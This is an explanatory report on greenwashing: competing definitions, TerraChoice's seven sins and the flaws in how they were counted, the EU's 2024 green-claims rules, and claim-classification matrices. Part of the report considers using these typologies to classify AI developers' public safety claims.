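# Typologies of greenwashing and their use for classifying AI safety claims

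## What is greenwashing, and what is a typology of it for?

Greenwashing is communication that makes a product or company look better for the environment than it is. The word dates from 1986, when the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld used it in an essay about a card he had found in a hotel room in Fiji. *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) reproduces the card's text. Under the words "Save Our Planet", the card, which was decorated with the recycling symbol, told guests how much water goes into washing towels used only once and asked them to hang up any towel they would use again. The hotel was expanding its buildings at the time with little regard for the land around them. Guests who reused their towels also saved the hotel money, according to NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*.

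Everything on the card could have been true, since fewer washes do save water. Westerveld objected to the contrast between a small, cheap, well-advertised environmental measure and the rest of what the business was doing.

For years, mostly activists used the word "greenwashing." Academic interest grew after 2005. Gatti and colleagues cite a count from one business database that rises from about 50 journal articles on the subject in 2005 to more than 500 in 2021. These articles define greenwashing in different ways.

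### Three definitions

TerraChoice, the environmental marketing firm behind the "seven sins", defined greenwashing in *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007) as misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or the environmental benefits of a product or service. Under this definition, greenwashing must give someone a false belief, or at least be likely to.

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) instead defines greenwashing by the company's behaviour, as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. A polluter that keeps quiet is therefore not greenwashing. Taken literally, the definition gives odd results, because it seems to include a heavy polluter that truthfully advertises one real improvement and exclude a clean company that lies about one product.

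*Greenwashing Revisited* (Seele and Gatti, 2017) also requires that someone accuse the company, a condition that neither of the others has. On this account, the accuser and the company produce greenwashing together, and whether something counts as greenwashing depends on the observer. Gatti and colleagues summarize this as "no accusation, no greenwashing". The argument is that the accusation is what damages a company's reputation, whether or not it is fair.

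Seele and Gatti then distinguish four cases by asking whether the message is misleading and whether anyone has accused the company. A misleading message that draws an accusation is genuine greenwashing. Gatti and colleagues, who extend the word to labour conditions, give the example of Nike. In 1997 a Nike representative showed a video of happy Vietnamese factory workers at a business conference, and two days later *The New York Times* ran a front-page article on bad conditions in Nike's Vietnamese plants. A misleading message that nobody has challenged is only "potential" greenwashing, as the Nike video presumably was for those two days. An accurate message that draws an accusation is "false greenwashing". The book's example is Chiquita, which critics in three countries accused of empty talk about cutting pesticides. Other scholars replied that the critics expected a large company to give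 up pesticides within weeks. An accurate message that nobody challenges is not greenwashing.

The scheme describes well how scandals happen, but it has a problem as a definition. To tell the Nike case from the Chiquita case, an observer still has to compare the message with the conduct, and the accusation doesn't help with that. The scheme also classifies the most successful deceptions, the ones nobody has noticed, as only potential greenwashing.

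### What scholars put into their definitions

Koch and Denner (2025), two communication researchers at the University of Mainz, studied how definitions of greenwashing differ. They searched five databases in December 2023, kept 332 peer-reviewed articles from 174 journals, and extracted 646 definitions. They recorded which elements each definition contained.

| Element | Share of the 646 definitions |
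|---|---|
| Some form of deceptiveness | 72.4% |
| A gap between words and deeds | 38.9% |
| A named recipient, such as consumers | 34.4% |
| Selective presentation of positive information | 26.6% |
| Intent | 11.1% |
| An accusation | 1.7% |

Few definitions therefore include Seele and Gatti's condition. The figure for intent is harder to interpret because it counts only explicit wording, so it doesn't distinguish scholars who think intent is unnecessary from those who think "deceptive" already implies it.

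Koch and Denner build their own definition from the common elements. They define greenwashing as a mismatch, intended or not, between environmental communication and practice, in which an organisation, through false, vague, irrelevant or selective information, portrays itself, its products or its processes as greener than they are.

They also point out that most earlier "gap" definitions don't specify whether the company overstates or understates what it does. Their Need for Balance Model treats both as the same kind of failure. Outsiders press a company to act and to report on its actions, and the company should report what it does, "nothing more, nothing less". Claiming too much is greenwashing, and claiming too little is called greenblushing or greenhushing. When outsiders detect either, they adjust their demands and the cycle repeats. The model is based on definitions rather than observation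 of companies, and it gives no way to judge how large a mismatch must be to matter. But it includes understatement, which a search for exaggeration would miss. Gatti and colleagues report that confusion over what counts as greenwashing has led some organisations to stop talking about their environmental work.

### Does greenwashing require intent?

*Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) reviews a smaller set of 79 definitions and proposes a much narrower one. Under that definition, an accusation of greenwashing is warranted only if six requirements are all met: the claim is about environmental performance, a private company makes it, it markets a product or service, the company cannot substantiate it, the company intends to deceive, and the company makes the claim to gain a competitive advantage.

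The intent requirement does not follow directly from their data. They counted the words in 79 definitions, then grouped them in a series of workshops. "Misleading" appears 19 times, while "deliberate" and "deliberately" appear nine times in total. They openly say that their result rests more on reasoning than on counting. The definitions therefore do not show that researchers in the field generally require intent, and Koch and Denner's larger count gives some reason to doubt that they do. Bowen, however, sees academic usage in *After greenwashing* as narrowing towards deliberate acts of disclosure, away from an older and more political sense of the word.

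There is a decent case for the strict view. Spaniol and colleagues worry that if people make the accusation loosely, consumers will assume that every company greenwashes, nobody will believe honest companies, and regulators will feel no pressure to act. Accusing a company of deceit is also serious, so it seems fair to require more evidence than an exaggerated adjective.

The case against requiring intent is mostly practical. Companies make honest mistakes and work from incomplete information, and an outsider can rarely tell these from deceit. Spaniol and colleagues concede that deceptive intent is often difficult to establish. They partly address this by assuming that rational companies know how well founded their own statements are. That seems optimistic about large organisations, where the person who writes the advertisement may never have spoken to the person who runs the plant. Even the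 accusation camp is not settled on intent. Seele and Gatti complained in 2017 that existing definitions overemphasise the intention to mislead, but in 2025, writing with Conti, they held that genuine greenwashing is always intentional.

One can avoid most of this by describing the statement rather than its author's intentions. A reader can establish that a claim is vague without knowing why the author left it vague.

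### The towel card again

Westerveld's own example shows that whether something counts as greenwashing can depend on the definition. By Delmas and Burbano's definition, the hotel was greenwashing because it was building carelessly while presenting itself as careful. By TerraChoice's, the answer depends on whether guests read the card as a remark about towels, which was true, or as a sign of how the hotel treated its surroundings, which was misleading. For Seele and Gatti, the card was only potential greenwashing until Westerveld published his essay, even though publication changed neither the card nor the hotel.

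The case that gave greenwashing its name probably fails the six requirements of Spaniol and colleagues, which form the strictest definition available. The hotel could have documented the water it saved, and nothing in the story proves that its managers meant to deceive anyone. A guest reading the card had already taken the room, so it is hard to see how the card gave the hotel an advantage over competitors.

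### Why the buyer cannot tell

In the summer of 2021 Adidas advertised a version of its Stan Smith shoe as "100% iconic, 50% recycled". A customer can see whether the shoe fits and will find out within a year whether it lasts, but can't tell from wearing it where the polyester came from. The polyester's origin is what economists call a credence quality, one that the buyer has to take on trust even after the purchase. Acting on complaints, the French advertising authority found that the claim lacked verifiable evidence and that the wording left unclear what was recycled.

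Sometimes only information from inside a company reveals that an environmental claim is misleading. McDonald's introduced paper straws in Britain in 2018 as an environmental improvement, and the public learned that they could not be recycled because a newspaper obtained an internal memo. Gatti and colleagues include the case in their book. An ordinary customer could not have checked the claim, and Spaniol and colleagues describe consumers as "often ill-equipped" to do such checking.

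Regulators could fill the gap, but in 2011 Delmas and Burbano found that American regulation of greenwashing was extremely limited and its enforcement highly uncertain. They considered this the main driver of greenwashing. Regulators have since become more active, particularly in the European Union. When nobody checks green claims, buyers can't tell true ones from false ones, and this also harms honest sellers. Koch and Denner cite research suggesting that scepticism about green claims may reduce sales of products that really are sustainable.

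### Definitions, typologies and measures

The greenwashing literature mixes up definitions, typologies and measures. A definition determines whether something is greenwashing. A typology sorts cases into kinds and gives a rule for assigning them. A measure quantifies how much greenwashing there is or how bad it is, and usually depends on the other two. For example, Koch and Denner report an earlier finding that 75% of the advertisements in a set of British and American magazines contained at least one of TerraChoice's "sins" of greenwashing. That figure is only as reliable as TerraChoice's typology, and a researcher whose definition required proof of intent could not have produced it from the magazines.

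A typology is useful if it covers the cases, its categories do not overlap, different people apply it the same way, and it shows the reader what to do next. Koch and Denner's four mechanisms of greenwashing (false, vague, irrelevant and selective information) are a convenient typology to test against these criteria.

These typologies cover examples of greenwashing fairly well. The towel card fits fairly easily under selective information. A photograph of a waterfall on a detergent bottle is harder to classify, because it asserts nothing that could be false or vague.

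A bigger difficulty is that the categories overlap. Koch and Denner list "inaccurate" under both accuracy and clarity, and they put "unsubstantiated" under relevance, where few readers would look for it. A single claim can also be both vague and selective. This does no harm when describing one advertisement, but a finding that vagueness is more common than falsehood would depend on how the claims that fit more than one category were classified.

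To test whether readers agree, Koch and Denner had two coders work through 30 of the articles and compared the results with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 for the elements of the definitions, and was 0.92 for intent. But the coders only had to decide whether a definition *mentions* intent. Deciding whether a company had such intent, or whether its slogan is too vague, takes far more judgement, so coders who agree on the first task may not agree on these.

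A specific label helps a reader decide what to do next, while "misleading" alone only raises suspicion. If a claim is labeled "vague", the reader can ask for a number, and if it is labeled "selective", the reader can ask for whatever the company left out. Spaniol and colleagues arranged their six requirements as a flowchart for much the same reason, so that people ask for the documentation before alleging deceit.

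### Safety claims by AI developers

Spaniol and colleagues list bluewashing, sportswashing and a dozen or so other terms derived from "greenwashing", including machinewashing, which concerns claims about ethical AI. This report covers safety claims, meaning public statements by an AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, about the risks of its models or how it manages those risks.

AI safety claims appear in several kinds of document. A system card is released with a model and describes the developer's tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. It is the closest of these documents to a product label, though it can run to hundreds of pages. A frontier safety framework is a policy on the company's own conduct that sets out which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. A launch post announces the model to customers and the press, and is openly promotional. Executives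 also write essays about what they expect from the technology and what their company stands for.

Different people can check different claims. Anyone can compare a launch post with the system card. Outside testers and government institutes can repeat some of the tests, but often on the developer's terms, and sometimes without access to the version of the model that the developer tested. Mostly only insiders can see whether a company keeps to its framework, so the public may depend on regulators, journalists and former employees, much as it depended on a leaked memo about straws. No one can check an essay's predictions until later events show whether they were right.

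The analogy with the shoe fails in one respect. Somebody in the supply chain knows how much of the polyester is recycled, but even the developer may be unable to check a claim that a model will behave safely in situations nobody has yet tried.

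## What are the seven sins of greenwashing, and how were they counted?

The best-known list of greenwashing types comes from the firm TerraChoice. In the spring of 2007, it sent researchers into six large chain stores to record every environmental claim they could find on a product. That November it published *The Six Sins of Greenwashing*, which sorted the misleading claims into six categories. TerraChoice added a seventh category in *Environmental Claims in Consumer Markets* (2009) and repeated the count with a much larger sample in *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010). All seven categories concern claims about products, but other authors later added sins for whole companies.

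TerraChoice collected green claims, tested them against official guidelines, and based its categories on patterns among the claims that failed, not on a theory of deception. The list therefore describes how green claims went wrong in a few stores in 2007, and TerraChoice did not design the categories to be mutually exclusive.

### The seven categories

A hidden trade-off is a claim that makes a product seem green based on one attribute, or an unreasonably narrow set of them, and ignores others that may matter more. The usual example is paper advertised for its recycled content, with no mention of the mill's energy use or what it releases into the air and water. Such claims are usually true. In *The Six Sins of Greenwashing*, TerraChoice told shoppers to ask whether a claim covers just one environmental issue, or a narrow set, and if so to look for information about the rest. It added that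 emphasising one issue isn't a problem, and often makes for better communication, but hiding a trade-off is. A shopper who answers yes to the question knows to look further, but can't yet tell whether the claim hides a trade-off.

The sin of "no proof" covers any claim that a shopper can't substantiate from easily accessible information or a reliable third-party certificate. Even a true claim backed by impeccable test results counts if the manufacturer doesn't make the evidence available to shoppers. In 2007, TerraChoice's researchers looked for evidence in the shop and on the product's website. Shoppers can check for this sin by asking whether the claim helps them find more information and evidence. TerraChoice's examples include facial tissues with an undocumented percentage of recycled fibre and lamps that promise energy efficiency without supporting evidence.

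TerraChoice called a claim vague if its wording was so broad or poorly defined that buyers would probably misunderstand it. "All natural" is an example, since arsenic and formaldehyde are natural too. TerraChoice also found garden insecticides labelled "chemical-free", and a wax paper that claimed "recycled content" without stating the amount, which could have been 0.1%. Shoppers can ask whether a claim's meaning is specific and self-evident and, if it isn't, whether the seller explains it. In 2009, for example, TerraChoice accepted "non-toxic" on cleaning products whose makers gave it a specific meaning and rejected it on the others.

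Irrelevance covers claims that may be true but don't help anyone choose. In 2007, makers of shaving gels, oven cleaners and window cleaners were still advertising that their products contained no CFCs, ozone-depleting chemicals that the law had banned decades earlier. Shoppers can check for irrelevance by asking, "Could all of the other products in this category make the same claim?" For CFC-free claims, the answer is clearly yes. Where the answer is less clear, TerraChoice advised shoppers to compare products and ask competing sellers.

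The lesser of two evils is a claim that may be true within a product category but distracts from the harm that the whole category does. Organic cigarettes are the standard example. The test for shoppers is whether the seller is trying to make them feel green about a kind of product with doubtful environmental value. The answer can depend on the buyer. TerraChoice conceded that some farms need insecticides and should choose the greenest one, but a homeowner may not need any for a lawn, so the same label could help the farm and mislead the homeowner. The firm seems to have become less sure of this sin. In 2009 it gave fuel-efficient sport-utility vehicles as another example, but in 2010 it wrote only that they, and organic cigarettes, "might be" examples.

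Fibbing means making a false claim. One dishwasher detergent came in a plastic container despite a claim that its package was "100% recycled paper". Another claim was that a caulking product was registered with Energy Star, the American government's energy-efficiency programme, but the programme's website suggested otherwise. Shoppers can easily check claims about certificates, because genuine certifiers publish lists, but most other claims are hard to check.

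The category added in 2009, worshipping false labels, covers words or images that falsely suggest that a third party has endorsed a product. TerraChoice described an American brand of aluminium foil with a seal-like image naming the manufacturer's own environmental programme. A year later, TerraChoice bought a "certified" mark from a stock-image website for $15. The 2007 list of questions has none for this category, but an appendix on eco-labels includes questions about whether shoppers can get a copy of the standard behind a label, who wrote it, and how anyone verifies that products meet it.

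False labels overlap with fibbing. A false claim of Energy Star registration also implies an endorsement that doesn't exist, but TerraChoice kept listing such claims under fibbing. It seems to have used fibbing for the misuse of real labels and the new category for invented ones, although the definition doesn't make that distinction. False labels also commonly overlap with other categories. For example, TerraChoice counted several air fresheners with a seal-like "CFC-free" mark as both falsely labelled and irrelevant.

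### From the shelf to the percentage

In 2007, the researchers recorded the product, what the claim asserted, any supporting information and any reference to further information for each claim. TerraChoice then compared the claims with published advice on green marketing from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Canadian consumer affairs office, the American consumer organisation Consumers Union and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It based the categories on the claims it found to be false or misleading.

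The second survey, in November 2008 and January 2009, extended to Britain and Australia and followed the same order. This time the guidelines came from the FTC, the Canadian and Australian competition authorities, and ISO 14021, the international standard for companies' environmental claims about their own products. If a claim looked vague on the pack but a website explained it, the researchers did not count it as vague. They also tried the phone numbers and websites on the labels. The same principal researcher did the fieldwork in every country, project leaders reviewed the first judgements, and the team agreed on one interpretation when a claim allowed several.

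TerraChoice tightened the procedure in 2010. Two analysts judged each product independently, the project lead resolved their disagreements, and the principal researcher rechecked a random 5% of the products. The firm did not publish how often the analysts disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on the project lead. By then the analysts tested each claim against both the official guidelines and the seven sins, which had originally been used only to sort claims that failed.

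These are the main North American results:

| | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with green claims | 1,018 | 2,219 | 5,296 |
| Claims | 1,753 | 4,996 | 12,061 |
| Products with no sin | 1 | 25 | about 4.4% |
| Hidden trade-off | 57% of claims | 71.3% of products | 27.4% of products |
| No proof | 26% of claims | 56.4% of products | 70.1% of products |
| Vagueness | 11% of claims | 56% of products in the US, 51% in Canada | 67.3% of products |

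The 2007 percentages are shares of claims. *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* refers to 454 "products" without proof, but 454 is 26% of the 1,753 claims and would be 45% of the 1,018 products. The percentages add up to 100% when the three smallest categories are included (irrelevance at 4%, fibbing and the lesser of two evils at about 1% each), which suggests that TerraChoice put every claim into exactly one category. Subtracting the counts for the other categories from 1,753 leaves 998 claims, or 57%, for hidden trade-offs, which fits this reading. TerraChoice didn't explain how it chose when a claim fitted two categories.

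The later percentages are shares of products, and one product can fall under several sins. In the American part of the 2009 survey, the seven percentages add up to 224%, so the average product fell under more than two sins. Because the unit changed between 2007 and 2009, the rise in the figure for unproven claims from 26% to 56.4% doesn't show that such claims more than doubled.

The 2007 figures also imply that practically no claim passed, including specific, truthful and documented ones. Most of those would have had to be classed as hidden trade-offs, since almost any specific claim concerns a single attribute. This may be why that category was so large. The explanation fits TerraChoice's 2009 warning that even a verified "organic" claim on cosmetics risks being a hidden trade-off, because it addresses only one aspect of the product's life cycle.

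The share of clean products is a strict measure, because one bad claim disqualifies a product, and by 2010 the average product carried more than two claims. TerraChoice wrote that this share appeared to have doubled in each of the last two years, from about 1% to less than 2% to almost 4.5%. By its own counts, the first two figures should be 0.1% (one product in 1,018) and 1.1% (25 in 2,219), so the improvement, if real, was steeper than the firm claimed.

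The change may not have been entirely real. The 2010 survey concentrated on home and family products, and it added specialist shops and small "green boutiques" after critics complained that the earlier samples lacked them. At the big stores, 5.6% of products were free of the sins, compared with 0.5% at the boutiques, which specialized in green goods. None of the 168 toys was free of them, and TerraChoice attributed much of the overall rise in unproven claims to toys and baby products advertised as free of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. Parents might find such a claim useful even if they had no way to check it.

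### The trade-off that shrank

Between 2009 and 2010, the share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3% to 27.4%. Manufacturers could hardly have reformed that quickly, and TerraChoice attributed the fall "at least partially" to differences in how it defined and applied the category in the two years.

The two reports give the same definition, down to the example about paper from a sustainably harvested forest. So the change must have happened in the analysts' working rules, which TerraChoice did not publish. The analysts may have at first counted nearly any claim about a single attribute, and later counted only claims that used the attribute to suggest that the whole product was green. The printed definition supports the narrower count, though the shopper's question could lead analysts to the broader one. Yet on the same page as its admission, TerraChoice wrote that it had applied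 "the same tests as we have in past years".

The 2009 figures from other countries also suggest that the rule for hidden trade-offs was loose. Researchers found them on 98% of British products and 94% of Australian ones, compared with 73% in the United States and 70% in Canada. British and Australian marketers may have been worse, though TerraChoice saw very similar patterns in all four countries. Either way, a category that covers 98% of products does little to help a shopper choose between them. By 2010 the firm was calling hidden trade-offs "unusually common" on building products because almost 40% of them had one, far below the rate in any country in the previous survey.

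This affects the headline result, because a product whose only fault in 2009 was a hidden trade-off could have been counted as clean in 2010 with the same words on its label. TerraChoice called the increase in clean products statistically significant, but a significance test accounts for chance in sampling and can't correct for a change in the rule. Greenwashing may have declined in those years, but readers can't tell by how much from the reports, because TerraChoice didn't publish a recount of the 2009 products under the 2010 rule.

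In the advice on eco-labels in its 2007 report, TerraChoice wrote that a sound environmental standard should produce consistent results, so that different reviewers would probably reach the same conclusion about a product. That is also a good standard for judging TerraChoice's own categories, and by its own account the firm had not kept the largest one consistent from one survey to the next.

### Makower's objections and Case's replies

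Joel Makower, an American writer on green business, reviewed all three reports and grew more critical each time. In his column on the first, also titled *The Six Sins of Greenwashing*, he admitted that he had not believed the findings and had assumed an impossibly high standard. Scot Case, the TerraChoice vice-president and the report's main author, told him that the firm had simply asked what proof there was for each claim, and that the vast majority of products failed on such simple questions. The only product that passed was a Canadian retailer's own-brand paper. Makower was largely persuaded, but much of what TerraChoice had found looked to him like "less sin than sloppiness", because he understood greenwashing as an intentional effort to misrepresent.

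By 2009 Makower thought the standard was too strict. In Trellis' *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* he credited TerraChoice with a public service but accused it of lumping imperfect claims together with fraudulent ones to produce a sensational figure. Case answered that many manufacturers made specific, legitimate claims and then spoiled them with an outrageous one. He gave the example of a manufacturer that states its product's 30% post-consumer recycled content, meaning material recovered from things people have used and thrown away, and then calls it the greenest product ever made. Makower replied that this was ordinary advertising hype, no different from a mattress company's promise of a better night's sleep.

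Case replied that green claims need more precise language because they concern things consumers can't see. Shoppers can't measure a refrigerator's energy use, for example. Case had bought one that used twice as much electricity as the manufacturer claimed, although Makower considered that fraud rather than greenwashing. Case has the stronger argument here, because greenness, unlike the comfort of a mattress, is a credence quality. His argument justifies asking for proof, but it doesn't answer Makower's complaint that a missing web link and an invented certificate both put a product among the 98%.

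Their sharpest disagreement was about Greenlist, a system that SC Johnson, the maker of Windex and Raid, had used since 2001 to reduce toxic ingredients in its products. Greenlist had won a Presidential Green Chemistry Award, but the company certified itself. Case called Greenlist "a wonderful program" and said the test for a label was whether consumers could find out exactly what it meant. Makower searched the web and found an explanation on the company's site in ten seconds.

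Case's test differs from the report's definition, under which a label is false if it gives the impression of a third party's endorsement where none exists. A good explanation on a website doesn't necessarily dispel that impression, so Greenlist could well fail the report's test even though it seems to pass Case's. Nobody outside TerraChoice knows how the firm classified Greenlist. A year later, Makower was still only "pretty sure" that the firm had counted it as greenwashing.

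Makower couldn't reach a firmer conclusion because TerraChoice named no products. Its president, Scott McDougall, told him that names would distract from the study's lessons and encourage "a witch hunt", and that identifying culprits was a job for bodies such as the FTC. Makower replied in Trellis' *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?* that even anonymous examples would help readers see what standard the firm applied. His reply is a little unfair to the earlier reports, which describe several unnamed products, including the foil and the detergent in the plastic container. But readers can't recheck thousands of judgements from a few examples. An anonymised list of claims and verdicts would have let them do so without shaming any company.

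In the same column, Makower accused the report itself of three of the sins. He said it offered no proof, because it published no supporting data and no independent party had verified the results. He called it vague, because "greenwash" has no legal definition and TerraChoice stretched the term to cover valid claims with poor documentation. He also called it irrelevant, because condemning such claims doesn't help people make green choices. The second and third charges are partly rhetorical, but the first is accurate. Without the supporting data, readers can't work out what happened to the hidden trade-off.

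### Who sells the remedy?

TerraChoice also had a commercial interest in the results. It ran EcoLogo, a certification programme set up by the Canadian government, and advised companies on green marketing. The first recommendation to shoppers in *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* is to look for eco-labels such as EcoLogo and its American counterpart, Green Seal. The report also names both labels in its advice to marketers on avoiding hidden trade-offs and unproven claims. The 2009 report introduces TerraChoice and EcoLogo on the same page but doesn't mention that TerraChoice ran EcoLogo. In 2010 Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing company, bought TerraChoice. Its environmental division sold verification of green claims, and two of its marks were on TerraChoice's list of legitimate labels that year.

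Makower pointed out that a company selling certificates gains when marketers worry about greenwashing. He also disclosed that his own publisher had an unrelated partnership with the same division of Underwriters Laboratories.

The interest doesn't show that the counts are wrong, and one result is evidence against bias. In 2010, just over 30% of the products certified by EcoLogo, Green Seal or the Nordic Swan were free of sins. That is about seven times the overall rate, which is good publicity for certification, but TerraChoice still failed nearly 70% of a group that included its own customers' products. The interest probably affected the choice of categories more than the counting. Third-party certification is the natural remedy for two of the seven sins, no proof and false labels, and the firm also recommended multi-attribute labels like EcoLogo as a way to avoid hidden trade-offs.

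### One product, seven tests

In Case's example of the scheme applied to a single package, a roll of paper towels carries two statements, "30% post-consumer recycled content", which is true, and "the greenest product ever made".

| Test | "30% post-consumer recycled content" | "The greenest product ever made" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | Depends on how strictly the reader applies the test | Fails if recycled content is the only basis for it |
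| No proof | Passes if the shop, the website or a certificate supplies evidence | Fails |
| Vagueness | Passes if the towels, and not just the wrapper, contain the 30% | Fails |
| False labels | Passes | Passes, unless it sits inside something that looks like a seal |
| Irrelevance | Passes, unless most rival towels contain as much | Passes |
| Lesser of two evils | Depends on the reader's view of disposable towels | Depends on the same view |
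| Fibbing | Passes | Fails, or nobody can check it |

The superlative alone is enough to make the roll fail. Its maker could support the claim only by comparing the roll with everything anyone has ever manufactured, and "greenest" has no agreed meaning. It is less clear whether the claim is also a fib. Some readers will call it false, because some product somewhere must do less harm than a paper towel, while others will agree with Makower that it is hype nobody takes literally. Oddly, the claim passes the test for irrelevance, which is meant to catch claims that every competitor could make, because at most one product in the world could truthfully make this one.

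If the maker deletes the superlative and documents the 30%, the package states a fact that buyers can use. It then passes five of the tests, as long as its rivals contain less recycled fibre. The lesser of two evils remains open, because someone who thinks people should use cloths will see the whole category as wasteful. So does the hidden trade-off, because the towels may come from a mill that uses a lot of water and bleach, which the package doesn't mention. An analyst who counts every single-attribute claim as a hidden trade-off will fail the towels, but one who counts only claims suggesting that the product is green overall will pass them. The maker has done everything Case asked but can't tell from the printed definition which reading an analyst will use.

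Next to "the greenest product ever made", the 30% also looks like the reason for the boast, so a reader who would have accepted the number by itself may now see a hidden trade-off. That problem comes from the two statements together, but anyone counting claims, as in 2007, has to assign it to one of them. Counting products avoids that choice, but this roll is then recorded as the same failure as one whose maker invented the 30%.

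### The categories that became law

The European Union has since banned several practices that closely resemble TerraChoice's categories. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) adds them to the blacklist in the EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices, which lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Authorities don't have to show that a blacklisted practice influenced anyone's purchase. For other misleading practices, they have to show that the practice would probably lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

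Vagueness is the sin with the clearest counterpart in the directive. A company may no longer make a generic environmental claim, such as "eco-friendly" or "green", unless it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim or specifies what it means, clearly and prominently, on the same medium. The directive defines such performance as compliance with the EU Ecolabel or a similar officially recognised national or regional label, or top performance under other EU laws. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, while a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources is specific. The rule is stricter than TerraChoice's test, which accepted an explanation on a website. The European Commission's non-binding guide, *Questions & Answers* (2026), repeats earlier advice that a company with no room to specify a claim should generally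 not make it.

To address false labels, the EU bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or are based on a certification scheme. Here too the EU went further than TerraChoice, because a label can break the rule even if nobody would mistake it for a third party's endorsement. According to the European Commission, the company that displays a label may own the scheme behind it, but other companies must be able to join on fair terms, and a legally separate third party must monitor compliance. If SC Johnson used its Greenlist label on a European package today as a mark of environmental quality, explaining the label clearly on its website would not be enough to make it lawful.

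The ban on presenting legal requirements as merits covers the typical case of irrelevance. A company may not advertise as a distinctive feature that its product lacks a substance if the law already forbids that substance in every product of the kind, as with the CFC-free shaving gel. Other irrelevant benefits are not on the blacklist, and authorities assess them case by case. The European Union's examples are bottled water advertised as gluten-free and paper sheets advertised as plastic-free.

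The EU also bans claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it. "Made with recycled material" is illegal if it gives the impression that the whole product is recycled when only the packaging is. This rule resembles the hidden trade-off but is narrower, and it is much easier to apply because an inspector can establish which part of a product contains recycled material without deciding whether water use matters more than forestry. Paper towels made entirely from recycled fibre in a polluting mill would pass if the maker claimed only that the fibre was recycled.

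The other three categories have no new entry on the blacklist. The older rules already covered false claims. The rules only partly cover the sin of no proof. A company that makes a generic claim must demonstrate its performance, and one that promises future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan and regular independent verification. A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have set much fuller requirements for evidence, but it stalled in the summer of 2025 (Legal 500, *Talk Green, Prove Green*, 2026). Nothing on the list corresponds to the sin of the lesser of two evils. The EU also banned claims that a product is climate-neutral because its maker has paid to offset the emissions, which TerraChoice had no category for.

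These rules settle the case of the paper towels more clearly than TerraChoice could. Mondaq's *The EU EmpCo Directive*, a legal briefing, notes that a specific figure such as "50% recycled materials" remains lawful if the company can substantiate it and it isn't misleading. "The greenest product ever made" would almost certainly count as generic, and even an official ecolabel would not justify it, since an ecolabel shows that a product performs well, not that it is the best ever made. If the maker argued that the 30% printed next to the claim makes it specific, a claim about the whole product would then rest on one aspect of it, which the rule on partial claims forbids.

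The directive applies only to what companies tell consumers. Reports to investors and messages between businesses usually fall outside it, unless a company reuses the material in consumer advertising. Member states had to apply the rules from 27 September 2026, with no transition period, even to goods already on shelves. A company can cover an old claim with a sticker instead of destroying the stock, and authorities may be lenient at first.

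Directives take effect through national law, and many countries were late. Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026) counts nine without final national rules on the day the directive began to apply, including France, Spain, Poland and Sweden. Mondaq lists eight, including the Netherlands, which is not on Mayer Brown's list. Authorities in those countries can still act against misleading green claims under the older rules, but they have to assess each case on its merits.

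## Can an advertisement mislead without a false claim?

An advertisement can mislead through its wording or its presentation. In claim-based deception, the words state something false, omit something important or are unclear. In executional deception, the images, colours, sounds or format mislead, even if the advertisement claims nothing false. ("Execution" is the advertising term for how a message is presented.) The photograph of a waterfall on a detergent bottle may be an example. TerraChoice's categories mostly concern wording, although a false label may consist of only an image.

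### The claim matrix

In 1991 three American marketing researchers, Norman Kangun, Les Carlson and Stephen Grove, sorted misleading environmental claims into false claims, claims that omit important information, and claims that use vague or ambiguous terms. An advertisement can therefore mislead without making a false claim. They examined every issue of 18 magazines from 1989 and 1990 and found at least one misleading claim in 58% of the green advertisements. TerraChoice later used the same one-claim threshold when it counted products.

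Two years later, *A Content-Analysis of Environmental Advertising Claims* (Carlson, Grove and Kangun, 1993) combined this scheme with a second one, which sorts claims by subject. A product claim concerns an attribute of the product, and a process claim concerns how the company makes or disposes of it. An image claim concerns the company's reputation, linking the company to a popular environmental cause. An environmental fact is a statement about the environment at large, such as one about the state of the forests. The examples below illustrate the cells and do not come from the study.

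| What the claim is about | Vague | Omission | False | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "All natural" on a detergent | "Recyclable" on a cup that hardly any recycling plant accepts | "100% recycled paper" on a plastic container | "30% post-consumer recycled content", with evidence |
| Process | "Responsibly made" | "We reuse our cooling water", from a mill that pollutes a river | "We treat all our waste water", from a mill that doesn't | "Made entirely with renewable energy", with evidence |
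| Image | "We care about the planet" | "We plant trees", from a company that clears more forest than it plants | "Partner of" a charity that has no such agreement | A donation, with the amount and the recipient |
| Environmental fact | | "Forests absorb carbon dioxide", in an airline's advertisement | | "A dripping tap wastes water", in a plumber's advertisement |

Both schemes also have a "combination" category for claims that fit more than one of the others, so the full matrix has 25 cells and every claim belongs in exactly one. Coders therefore don't have to choose between overlapping categories, as they do with TerraChoice's list. The combination category loses some detail, because a claim that is vague and false goes in the same column as one that is vague and incomplete. The matrix also has a category for claims that are not misleading, which TerraChoice's list lacks.

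The airline's remark about forests is the hardest example to classify. It is true, clear and not about the airline. A coder who looks only at the sentence will accept it, but one who considers why an airline would print it and what a passenger might conclude will mark it as an omission. The matrix doesn't determine which classification is right.

In the results, claims about product benefits and claims meant to improve a company's image were the most likely to be judged misleading. The finding about image claims matters because such advertising was common. *Shades of Green* (Banerjee, Gulas and Iyer, 1995) analysed 95 television and 173 print advertisements and found that most of the advertisers promoted a green corporate image rather than the environmental benefits of a product or service. It used a convenience sample, so the result may not hold for green advertising in general.

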